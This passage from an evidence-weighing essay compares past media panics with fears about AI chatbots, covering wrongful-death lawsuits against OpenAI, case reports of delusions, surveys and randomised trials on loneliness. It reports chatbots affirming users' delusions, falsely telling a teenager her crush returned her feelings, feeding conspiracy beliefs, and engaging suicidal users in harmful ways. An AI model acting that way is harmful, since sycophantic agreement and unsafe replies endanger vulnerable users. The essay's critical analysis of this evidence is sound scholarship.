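The parents said that OpenAI's automated systems had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. Both counts may be accurate. The referrals show that one safeguard sometimes worked, but the flags suggest that OpenAI's software repeatedly detected the danger while the conversations continued. That is a serious criticism of the company even if Adam would have died anyway.

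*Raine* is still pending. In February 2026 a California court grouped it with eleven similar cases (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) summarises a motion in which the plaintiffs' lawyers described eight of the twelve. Five of those eight concerned the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Separate rules for teenagers would not have protected the three adults.

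By December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care, so OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. The families reply that OpenAI made design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, that are product defects.

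One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that after Mathias mentioned a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT became a kind of philosophical mentor and fed him increasingly dark ideas. He told KQED, for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The original group of suits concerned GPT-4o, but Mathias died three months after OpenAI began to introduce age prediction. If the allegations are right, the newer protections failed or never reached him.

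Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states did so on 14 October, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe. That may be easier to prove than the cause of a particular death, because much of it depends on what the company said and knew.

### Delusions linked to chatbots

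Doctors and lawyers have also described people who developed delusions while using chatbots, sometimes calling this "AI psychosis". *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to a London hospital. For a week she had had a cold, behaved bizarrely and not slept at all. She spoke rapidly, believed she had special importance and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians.

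Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She later said, "I would stay up at night for 5 hours speaking to it," and called it a replacement friend.

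She recovered over three weeks with an antipsychotic drug and a short course of sedatives. About two months after she first fell ill, she became depressed, and she was diagnosed with bipolar disorder. Aquilina lists many other possible causes. The girl had a history of anxiety, low mood and suicidal thoughts, and a relative with a mood disorder. She was under pressure at school and had suffered romantic rejections. She probably had a virus, and she had been drinking high-caffeine energy drinks.

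The chatbot might have strengthened her delusions by agreeing with them, or the late nights might have deprived her of sleep, which can set off mania in people prone to it. If lost sleep was the cause, a chatbot that gave sensible replies could have done the same harm. Her developing mania might also have driven her chatbot use, because people who are becoming manic sleep less, talk more and take up grand ideas. Aquilina is rightly cautious, concluding only that chatbots may help to trigger or prolong serious mental illness in combination with other risks.

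The same difficulty appears in *"You're Not Crazy"* (2025), a report by Pierre and colleagues on a 26-year-old woman with no earlier psychosis. She came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot, and the chat logs show it encouraged her. She was also short of sleep and taking prescription stimulants. She recovered after treatment, but the delusions returned three months later.

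Doctors who suspect that a drug causes a side effect often stop the drug to see whether the symptom goes away, and sometimes restart it to see whether the symptom returns. This woman's relapse looks a little like that test. But she had also stopped her antipsychotic medication and gone back to the stimulants, so the relapse doesn't show that the chatbot was the cause. In the 13-year-old's case, the parents took away the phone shortly before doctors gave her an antipsychotic, and either might have helped.

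Court cases offer further accounts, with even less clinical detail. In one, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*). Another suit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT had fed Soelberg's belief in conspiracies against him and portrayed him as a warrior with a divine purpose. Courthouse News reported that a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause the case in April 2026, but the ruling was about overlapping lawsuits, not whether the allegations were true.

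### A hundred thousand deaths with no effect from AI

A good case report can establish that something happened and suggest how. The chat logs show that chatbots have agreed with delusions and talked to suicidal teenagers in ways that counsellors would condemn. This could plausibly harm someone. But a case report can't establish how often such harm occurs, and it can rarely show that the person would otherwise have been all right.

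For the second problem we need the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs whatever the medium's effect. The World Health Organization's *Suicide worldwide in 2021* (2025) estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide that year, or about 9 in every 100,000. If we round this to 10 and apply it to a billion users, we get:

1,000,000,000 × 10 ÷ 100,000 = 100,000 deaths a year

So if AI had no effect on suicide, about 270 users would still die by suicide every day. Minors have a lower rate, but at 3 per 100,000, about 3,000 of the roughly 100 million minors who use ChatGPT each week would die by suicide each year. These figures are rough, since users differ from the world's population in age and country and some accounts are duplicates. But the estimates would have to be many times too high before a few dozen lawsuits stood out against them.

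Some of these people will have told the chatbot how they felt, as OpenAI estimates that more than a million users do each week. Suppose one in ten of those who died had told a chatbot in their last weeks. Even if AI had no effect, there would be 10,000 conversations a year in which someone talked to a chatbot about suicide and then died. In some of them the chatbot would have replied badly. Grieving relatives who found such a conversation would probably blame it, and they might be right, but these conversations would exist even if chatbots had contributed to none of the deaths.

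If chatbots raised or lowered their users' risk of suicide by 1%, there would be 1,000 more or fewer deaths a year. The 33 suits in San Francisco are compatible with either effect, and with much larger ones. Case reports miss most of the benefit because people whom a chatbot has talked out of suicide have no reason to sue, and most of them never appear in the news.

Zuromski and colleagues, who work for the American helpline Crisis Text Line, reviewed the research on young people and found no study that had followed chatbot users over time to measure the effect on suicide risk. Yet they write that the deaths of the two boys "demonstrated the serious harm" that chatbots can do. The deaths make that harm plausible, but "demonstrated" is too strong without such a study.

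Case reports are much more informative when the condition they describe almost never occurs otherwise. In 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia noticed babies with severely shortened limbs whose mothers had taken the sedative thalidomide. The defect was so rare that a few cases were enough for the doctors to correctly suspect the drug. Suicide and psychosis are common enough that case reports of them need a comparison group.

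People with psychosis had delusions about radio and television when these were new. Even delusions about chatbots, which nobody could have had before chatbots existed, may therefore be the same illness with a new subject. To learn whether chatbots cause additional psychosis, researchers have to count all new cases of psychosis, including those that have nothing to do with chatbots.

### What a chat log adds

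The evidence about chatbots is nevertheless better than Wertham's. Anyone could buy the comics he condemned and check their content, but nobody had a record of which page a child was reading on a given day or what the child thought of it. Wertham had to reconstruct this from interviews, often conducted by other people, and readers had to trust his account of them.

A chat log records what the product and this user said to each other, and usually when. It can show who first mentioned suicide, whether a belief in supernatural powers began with the girl or the chatbot, and how many hours she spent on it at night. A clear order of events can at least rule out some explanations. Both sides in a lawsuit can examine the log, so a lawyer who changed a child's age or split one user into five would soon be caught.

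*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger et al., 2025) describes a man who replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. He was poisoned so badly that he became paranoid and began to hallucinate. When his doctors asked ChatGPT a similar question, the response included bromide, but they couldn't get a log of his conversation and so could not establish what answers he had received.

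Logs still have to be read as a whole. The families' lawyers quote the worst replies, OpenAI quotes the referrals to helplines, and a newspaper has room for only a few lines of either. Even a complete log leaves out the rest of the person's life, such as what happened at school, what a friend said, or whether the person had stopped taking medication. Logs largely prevent the inaccuracies found in Wertham's cases, but accurate stories may still be unusual, which was the problem with *The War of the Worlds*.

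So a single chat log can justify some changes by an AI company but not others. If a chatbot offers to help a teenager with a suicide note, the company should fix that immediately, even without knowing whether the offer changed the outcome, because hardly anyone loses anything if the chatbot stops making it. But if the company barred all minors from an assistant, millions of them would lose something they find useful, and some may be safer with it than without. That decision depends on how many users are harmed and how many are helped, which the company can't learn from lawsuits, however many are filed.

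## Surveys, cohort studies and natural experiments

To find out how many users an assistant harms and how many it helps, researchers must compare users with similar non-users, or heavy users with light ones. Surveys are the cheapest way. They have repeatedly found that young people who treat a chatbot as a friend are lonelier than others, which fits the fear that chatbots cause loneliness but also fits other explanations.

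### Three explanations for one correlation

Suppose teenagers who talk to a chatbot every night are more depressed than teenagers who don't. The chatbot might be making them depressed, perhaps by keeping them awake. Depressed teenagers might turn to a chatbot because nobody else is awake late at night. Or something else, such as bullying at school, might cause both the depression and the late-night chats. All three could be true at once, and a one-time survey can't separate them.

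McBain and colleagues found that 27.7% of young Americans who had recently discussed their mental health with a doctor had also asked a chatbot for advice about it, compared with 19.2% of all respondents. The survey asked about doctors in the past six months but about chatbots at any time, so some respondents may have gone to the chatbot first. The difference therefore doesn't show that people who are already struggling seek out chatbots.

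A cohort study can show whether chatbot use or low mood came first, because researchers can check whether people who use a chatbot more at one point feel worse later, after allowing for how they felt at the start. But something else may cause both. If classmates start bullying a girl in March, she might start using a chatbot in April and become depressed in June, and the chatbot would look like the cause.

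A natural experiment deals better with this problem because something outside people's control determines who gets the medium. If a mountain delays television in one town until years after another town gets it, the difference in access isn't due to how aggressive the children already were. The towns may still differ in other ways, so researchers look for places that were similar before television arrived.

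### Television and violent films

The Canadian psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams found such a town in British Columbia and called it Notel. It lay in a valley and had no television reception until late 1973. Williams's team studied Notel just before television arrived and again two years later, along with two similar towns that already had it. *The Impact of Television* (1986) describes the results.

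Observers watched about 45 young children at play in both years and recorded how often they hit, pushed or insulted each other. Physical aggression rose by about 160% among the Notel children and changed little in the other two towns. Notel's children had also scored higher than the others on creativity tests, but they lost that lead.

These results supported the old fear about television and aggression. But only one town in the study gained television, and the observers followed few children there, so a few aggressive boys or a change of teachers could have caused much of the rise. In a later study, Tony Charlton and colleagues filmed children in playgrounds before and after television reached the Atlantic island of St Helena in 1995, and saw no comparable rise in aggression.

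Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro's *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* (2008) covered far more places. Television came to American cities at different times, partly because the FCC stopped licensing new stations between 1948 and 1952. Some children therefore had television from birth, while children in other cities started school without it. The study compared the 1965 test scores of roughly 300,000 of these pupils.

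They estimated that each extra year of television before school raised scores by 0.02 standard deviations, which would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. The data were compatible with no effect, but not with a loss of more than about 0.03 standard deviations a year. The estimated benefit was largest for children whose families didn't mainly speak English at home, perhaps because television taught them some English. The results were evidence against the theory that television dulls children's minds, at least for 1950s television, but the study didn't measure aggression.

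In *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?* (2009), Gordon Dahl and Stefano DellaVigna compared reported assaults in the United States on days with larger and smaller audiences for violent films between 1995 and 2004. They used release dates as a natural experiment because studios don't schedule violent blockbusters according to how many assaults are likely that weekend.

Assaults fell when more people watched violent films. For every extra million viewers, violent crime was 1.1% to 1.3% lower between 6 p.m. and midnight, and even lower in the six hours after that. Dahl and DellaVigna estimated that violent films prevented almost 1,000 assaults on an average weekend. They attribute this to the films attracting the kind of young men who get into fights, and to men in a cinema not being out drinking. They found no rise in violence over the next three weeks, but couldn't measure effects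 over years.

This doesn't refute the laboratory studies in which violent films made people more aggressive. Those studies compared watching a violent film with watching a dull one, while Dahl and DellaVigna compared watching one with whatever people would otherwise do on a Saturday night. The choice of comparison matters for AI too. A chatbot might be worse company than a friend but still help a teenager who would otherwise lie awake alone.

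### Video games

Przybylski and Weinstein (2019), in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, found no link between violent games and aggression, although politicians had claimed after the shooting at Columbine that such games could make children dangerous. They interviewed 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds and an equal number of their carers. The teenagers listed the games they had been playing, and the researchers used official age ratings to judge how violent these were. The carers, who might be more candid, reported on the teenagers' aggressive behaviour in the past month. The researchers had committed to a plan of analysis in advance, so they couldn't try different calculations until one showed a link.

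However, the survey can't rule out a weak link. If the true correlation were 0.06 (on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), a study of about 1,000 people would detect it only about half the time. *The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression* defends the opposing view by arguing that some studies will inevitably miss the effect because it is typically "not large".

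Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play*, pooled 28 samples with about 21,000 young people followed over time. The average correlation between aggressive games and later aggression was 0.059. Squaring that figure shows that the two shared about a third of 1% of their variation. The correlation was smaller in better-designed studies and close to zero in the best of them. It was also smaller over longer periods, though it should have grown if the damage built up with years of play.

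Other researchers read the evidence differently. *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects* cites several meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results) that found a positive link between violent games and aggression. One of these, by Prescott and colleagues, pooled long-term studies and estimated the link at about 0.08 after allowing for earlier aggression and other differences. The two sides' average estimates differ by only a couple of hundredths, and they mainly disagree about whether such a small number reflects a real effect or flaws in the studies. Both estimates are far too small to support the fear that games turn ordinary teenagers into killers.

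### Social media and small averages

Researchers have had a similar argument about social media. Amy Orben, who described the cycle of technology panics, and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 American and British adolescents in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019). They ran the many calculations that a reasonable researcher might have chosen, and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being and that eating potatoes had almost as negative an association with it.

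Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues reanalysed the same surveys in 2022. They objected that Orben and Przybylski had combined social media with television and girls with boys, and had adjusted for factors that social media might itself affect. When they looked only at girls and social media, they found typical associations of about −0.11 to −0.24. The strongest corresponds to almost 6% of the variation, which is not trivial. But this is a correlation, and it could arise because unhappy girls spend more time on social media.

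Even a tiny average effect could matter if it is causal, because so many people use these products. In a hypothetical population of 100 million minors, half are heavy users of some product, half are light users, and 10% of the light users are depressed. If heavy use had a correlation of 0.06 with distress and was responsible for the whole correlation, about 12% of the heavy users would be depressed, or roughly a million extra cases. If unhappiness caused the heavy use instead, heavy use would add no cases. At this scale, finding out what causes the correlation is more important than arguing over whether 0.06 is small.

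An average also combines uses that may have different effects. According to the World Happiness Report (2026), young people who go online to communicate, learn, follow the news or create things tend to be more satisfied with life, while those who use social media, play games or browse for fun tend to be less satisfied. Very heavy use of the internet for any of these activities is associated with lower satisfaction, especially among girls. In Latin America, using platforms built around social contact was associated with greater happiness, while heavy use of platforms where an algorithm picks the content tended to be associated with lower happiness.

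Haidt has also argued that social media can harm teenagers who barely use it, because their friends stop meeting in person. If so, users and non-users would be about equally badly off, and comparing them would miss most of the harm. Comparing whole towns, as Williams did, could detect that harm.

### Who uses an AI companion

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between 28 May and 21 August 2026, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт*. Gault (2026) reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that a third of them had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a companion reported more loneliness.

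The survey makes it unlikely that AI companions mainly attract people with no friends, which is a popular explanation for their use. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if the other 7% all used AI companions, more than three-quarters of companion users would still have had a close friend. In most countries, users were more likely to rate the companionship as medium than as high or low, although almost half of Australian users rated it highly, compared with 12% in Poland.

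Gallup's researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether other circumstances explain the link. In the same survey, safety at home, family finances and supportive relationships were more strongly linked to well-being than online habits were, according to *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026). A teenager who feels unsafe at home might well be lonely and also talk to a chatbot. So the survey is good evidence that lonely young people use AI companions more, which companies should know when designing them, but poor evidence that the companions made them lonely.

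American data have the same limitation. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who our children talk to at night* (2026), the JED Foundation, a youth mental health charity, found that 57% of middle and high school students used AI when they felt sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed, and that 12% used it for friendship or companionship. Students in these groups reported more anxiety and depression, but the researchers cautioned that children who are already struggling may be more likely to use a chatbot.

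The gap between JED's 12% and Gallup's 33% is probably due partly to age and country, and partly to what people count as companionship. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. While 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using it, 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Of the 237 people who shared their chat histories, 93% had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship.

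People who used Character.AI mainly for companionship had lower well-being, by about half a standard deviation. But people who used it more intensively, for whatever purpose, had higher well-being. Researchers who measured only how much people used the app might have concluded that it was good for them. Users with fewer friends and relatives to turn to were also more likely to seek companionship from the app, which suggests that at least some of the unhappiness came before they used it that way.

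People can also feel close to a chatbot without being much less lonely. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) surveyed 467 American and British adults who used AI socially. Those with the closest bonds were much more likely to say the relationship met their need for care and belonging, but their general loneliness differed only slightly from other users'. Three-quarters of the sample had this relationship with a general assistant such as ChatGPT, so restricting only companion apps would miss most such users.

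### Following users for a year

Two groups of researchers have each followed adult users for about a year. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed 2,149 people in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times, four months apart. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that between 26% and 30% used chatbots socially at any one time. A total of 979 people completed all four surveys.

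Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways. When they asked a single question about emotional isolation, people who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who had increased their use then felt more isolated, so the influence seemed to run in both directions. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, less connected people still turned to chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a loss of connection.

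The researchers also tracked events such as break-ups and house moves, which might have caused both loneliness and chatbot use. Break-ups tended to reduce social connection, but people didn't use chatbots more afterwards. This makes break-ups a less likely explanation for the link, though many other explanations remain. Folk and Dunn urged caution because they had not planned these analyses as a firm test. Some coverage was less careful, such as The Star's *Lonely?* (2026), which told readers that talking to a chatbot "will just make you lonelier".

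In the other study, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. They asked how large a part chatbots played in users' lives, whether users turned to them for companionship, and how much users confided in them. They proposed that chatbots lower well-being by taking time people would otherwise spend with each other.

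People who used chatbots heavily at the start usually still did a year later, when heavier users had slightly lower well-being. Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person (a standardized coefficient of −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being (0.14). Multiplying the two gives a very small effect of about −0.02, meaning that reduced human contact would lower the well-being of a user well above average in chatbot use by about a fiftieth of a standard deviation.

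Zhang and colleagues conclude that reduced contact "mainly" explains the link, but by their figures it would account for only about a quarter of it. After they controlled for contact, an association of about −0.06 remained. It was no longer statistically significant, but that only means the study was too small to distinguish it from zero.

The study also provides weaker evidence about cause than its year-long design suggests. The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they couldn't check whether it had fallen. They measured chatbot use, human contact and well-being at the same time, so they couldn't rule out that people had lost friends for some other reason and then turned to chatbots. Chatbot use in the first survey had no detectable direct link with well-being a year later.

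The sample is another problem. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and accepted only those who had used Character.AI for over a month and talked to at least three of its characters, so people who tried the app and disliked it were unlikely to be included. Then 63% of participants dropped out, mostly because they had left Prolific. Those who stayed had started out less happy and used the app less intensively than those who left. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but a correction can't establish what happened to the 743 people they didn't survey again.

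The fear that social media would replace human company did not always come true. Hales's *Social Media and Teen Self-Esteem*, a three-year study of 653 teenagers, found that early social media use was not associated with less time with friends and was associated with higher self-esteem among girls. The idea that chatbots replace human company is still plausible and worth testing properly.

Both year-long AI studies also involved only adults, with average ages of 40 and about 30. The results may not apply to teenagers, who are the focus of public alarm, because their friendships and habits are less settled.

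### What parents see and what teenagers describe

Parents have been prominent in the campaign for restrictions, but their worries may differ from their children's. For *What Parents Can See*, Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) collected 1,628 posts about young people's use of AI companions from parenting and teenage forums on Reddit. They used a language model to sort the posts by subject and checked a sample of its classifications against human judgements.

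| Share of posts that mention | Parenting forums | Teenage forums |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI for emotional support or advice | 19% | 31% |
| Using AI for romantic or sexual interaction | 36% | 25% |
| Sexual or other age-inappropriate content as a risk | 47% | 6% |
| Attachment and dependence as a risk | 16% | 19% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 5% | 27% |

Berkane and colleagues attribute the differences to what parents can notice. A parent who reads a chat log will spot sexual messages immediately, and hours of nightly use are hard to hide, but a conversation about a quarrel with a friend looks like any other. The parents in these posts mostly restricted or monitored the chatbot, and only 3% of their posts mentioned using it with their child.

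A simpler explanation for some of the gap is that parents are more likely to post on a forum when they find something shocking than when they find an ordinary chat. Only 139 of the posts came from parenting forums, and the parents and teenagers were not from the same families. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how common sexual content is. They do suggest that lawmakers who listen mainly to parents will concentrate on sexual content and underestimate both the emotional support that teenagers value and the dependence that can come with it. Teenagers raised dependence three times as often as sexual content, so they have some awareness of the risks.

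Who researchers should question depends on the harm they are studying. Carers could reasonably judge whether a teenager had been aggressive, as they did in Przybylski and Weinstein's study. They would be much worse at judging whether a chatbot had comforted or upset a teenager, since most young people who use one for comfort don't tell anyone.

### A natural experiment for AI

Williams could study Notel because television had not reached it. ChatGPT became available in most of the world on the same day, which left few places for comparison. But access to particular products still varies for reasons that users don't control. For instance, a delayed contract might mean that a phone company's customers in some regions get a free subscription to an assistant a year later than its customers elsewhere.

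Researchers could use such a delay much as Gentzkow and Shapiro used television licences. They would choose early and late regions where loneliness and mental health had followed similar trends over the previous few years, then survey the same teenagers before the offer and several times during the year. They would have to compare all the teenagers surveyed in each group of regions, whether or not they took up the offer, because those who did would again have selected themselves. If loneliness rose more in the early regions, and the gap shrank once the late regions got the offer, the assistant would be a likely cause. Comparing whole regions would also capture any effect on teenagers who never used the assistant but whose friends did.

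An AI company could run a similar comparison on its own users. An age-prediction system must have some cut-off above which it treats a person as an adult. Two 18-year-olds just above and just below the cut-off may be almost identical, but one gets the adult version of the assistant and the other gets the teenage version. If the company surveyed people close to the cut-off on both sides, it could estimate how much the difference between the versions affects them, but not whether they would be better off with no assistant.

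Either design would need a fairly common outcome, such as loneliness, poor sleep or visits to a doctor for anxiety. Suicide is too rare. If 100 million minors had the rate of 3 deaths per 100,000 assumed earlier, and half of them had access to an assistant, each half would have about 1,500 deaths in a year. Chance alone would usually make the two totals differ by several dozen, so researchers could reliably detect only a change of about 10% or more. Even if they studied every young person who uses ChatGPT, they could easily miss an effect of 100 deaths caused or prevented a year.

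## Randomised experiments: violent media and chatbots

A randomised experiment removes the main doubt about surveys. If chance decides who talks to a chatbot, lonely people are about equally likely to end up in either group, so a clear difference afterwards is probably due to the chatbot. But researchers can only run experiments that are reasonably safe, and they usually have to measure the results within minutes or weeks. Researchers who studied violent media therefore used mild substitutes for violence, and they argued for decades about what those substitutes showed.

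### Children and a Bobo doll

In 1961 the psychologist Albert Bandura, with Dorothea Ross and Sheila Ross, published an experiment on 72 children aged about three to five from Stanford University's nursery school. A third watched an adult attack a Bobo doll, an inflatable clown that bounces back up when knocked over. The adult punched it, kicked it, sat on it and hit it with a mallet. Another third watched an adult play quietly, and the rest watched nobody. An experimenter then mildly frustrated each child by taking away some attractive toys, and observers watched the child for 20 minutes in a room with a Bobo doll. Children who had seen the attack copied much of it, including the adult's words.

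In a 1963 sequel, some of the 96 children saw the attack on film, which made the work relevant to television. Their average aggression score was 92, compared with 83 for children who saw a live attack and 54 for those who saw none. Children who saw a film of an adult dressed as a cartoon cat had the highest average score, 99.

These experiments are good evidence that small children imitate what they see on a screen, but much weaker evidence that television makes children violent, since a Bobo doll is a toy made for hitting and nobody gets hurt. Some children may also have thought the adults were showing them what to do. In a later experiment, Bandura found that children copied less if they saw the adult punished, which gives some support to the old broadcasting and comics codes that required crime to be punished. When he offered the children rewards for copying, however, the difference disappeared,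 so they had learned the attack even when they saw it punished.

### Noise as a measure of aggression

Psychologists who studied violent video games mostly tested university students, who were unlikely to attack a doll, so many used a contest instead. The student plays a game, then competes with an unseen opponent to press a button faster. Before each round, the student sets the volume and length of the blast of noise that the opponent will hear after losing. There is no opponent, and a computer decides who wins. Researchers count louder or longer blasts as more aggressive.

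A noise blast differs from violence in that the student believes the opponent agreed to take part, the experimenter allows the noise and it does no lasting damage. Someone might choose a loud blast out of competitiveness, or to distract the opponent. People who do this aren't necessarily more likely to punch someone outside the experiment.

Researchers can also score the contest by the volume of the noise blasts, their length or both, and can count every round, only the first, or only those after a loss. Craig Anderson and Karen Dill's influential experiment, published in 2000, had 210 students play either the shooting game *Wolfenstein 3D* or the puzzle game *Myst*. Only one of four noise scores, the length of blasts after a lost round, was clearly higher for the shooting game. If four scores are unrelated and there is no real effect, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual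 5% threshold is about 19%.

The psychologist Malte Elson later catalogued more than 150 scoring methods in about 130 publications. Elson and colleagues also showed in 2014 that, with the same data, a game could appear to raise aggression, lower it or have no effect, depending on the scoring method. Researchers who choose the method after seeing the data can find an effect without intending to cheat.

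### The dispute over the pooled results

In 2010 Anderson and colleagues pooled 136 papers on violent games, with about 130,000 participants. In the experiments they considered best, the correlation between playing a violent game and aggressive behaviour was 0.21, equivalent to a difference of roughly 0.43 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen player of a violent game would be more aggressive than a randomly chosen player of a non-violent game about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if games had no effect.

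Christopher Ferguson and John Kilburn replied that Anderson's team had included many measures with little connection to serious aggression, and that its sample of unpublished studies looked biased. They thought even the overall estimate of about 0.15 was weak. In a 2015 analysis of 101 studies, Ferguson estimated the correlation with aggression at 0.06, though the analysis covered surveys as well as experiments.

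Joseph Hilgard, Christopher Engelhardt and Jeffrey Rouder reanalysed Anderson's data in 2017 and looked for publication bias, which arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. A small study has to find a large effect to be statistically significant, so if journals prefer significant results, the small published studies will show larger effects than the big ones. Hilgard's team found this pattern in the experiments on aggressive behaviour. After they corrected for it, the estimated effect was very small. The experiments that Anderson's team had rated best showed the strongest signs of bias. The surveys showed little sign of bias, but they can't separate cause from effect.

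Anderson and two colleagues answered that other methods of correction left a larger effect. No correction can recover unpublished studies, so new experiments are more convincing than further arguments about old ones. Hilgard and colleagues modified a shooting game to be more or less violent, had 275 male students play it, and in 2019 reported no difference in aggression. In an experiment published the same year, Simone Kühn and colleagues assigned adults to play *Grand Theft Auto V*, *The Sims 3* or nothing for two months. The 77 who completed it showed no meaningful change in aggression.

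So the surviving findings are modest. Children imitate aggression they have just watched, and violent games may make some adults slightly more aggressive in a laboratory for a few minutes. No experiment showed that games cause violent crime, and the long-term studies that Drummond and colleagues pooled give little reason to think that small effects build up.

### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

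The feared effects of chatbots are easier to study directly, because researchers can ask people whether they feel lonely. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to talk about anything they liked, a set personal topic (such as what they were grateful for) or a set impersonal one. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

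In the most alarming result, people who talked to ChatGPT longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after accounting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so this result has the same weakness as the surveys.

The randomly assigned groups differed only slightly. Voice users were a little less lonely and less dependent than text users. People given personal topics were a little lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent. Even these comparisons don't rest purely on random assignment, because the researchers adjusted for time spent talking, which the conditions had affected. Users of the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day and text users 4.4. If an expressive voice keeps people talking, and talking longer makes them lonelier, then adjusting for time would hide that harm.

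Loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the month of this trial. Everyone in it used ChatGPT, so Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot and couldn't rule out holidays or the time of year as the cause.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. A trial of this size would probably miss an effect much smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, so the result is evidence against a large harm or benefit, but not a small one.

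*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that participants who saw Replika as more humanlike also thought it had affected their relationships more. This is a correlation within the chatbot group, and the measure counted both helpful and harmful effects. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. This is some evidence against the idea that AI companions are inherently addictive, though people assigned to use Replika may differ from those who seek it out.

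In another trial, researchers at the University of British Columbia assigned 296 first-semester students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence diary entry every day for two weeks. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Their loneliness fell by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the diary, but it doesn't seem to have done any worse either.

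An earlier study, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), found that people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot. This needn't conflict with the later trials, because a conversation can cheer someone up for the evening without changing how lonely they feel two weeks later.

### Warmth in measured doses

A larger trial varied how friendly the chatbot was (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to a version of Meta's Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday.

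A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a "steering vector", a pattern they could add to those numbers to make the model seek a relationship with the user, or subtract to make it avoid one. They used five doses, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest). At +1 the model joked, showed interest in the user, and claimed to have feelings and experiences. At −1 it was formal and impersonal. They estimated that the median model released in 2025 was about as warm as a dose of 0.28. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional matters or British politics, and to use a model that either did or did not remember earlier conversations.

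People liked moderately warm models best, but warm models lost some of their appeal as the novelty wore off. In the first session, participants rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, partly because participants had come to like the cold models more. Warm models also left users in a slightly better mood after each conversation, but this benefit faded over the month.

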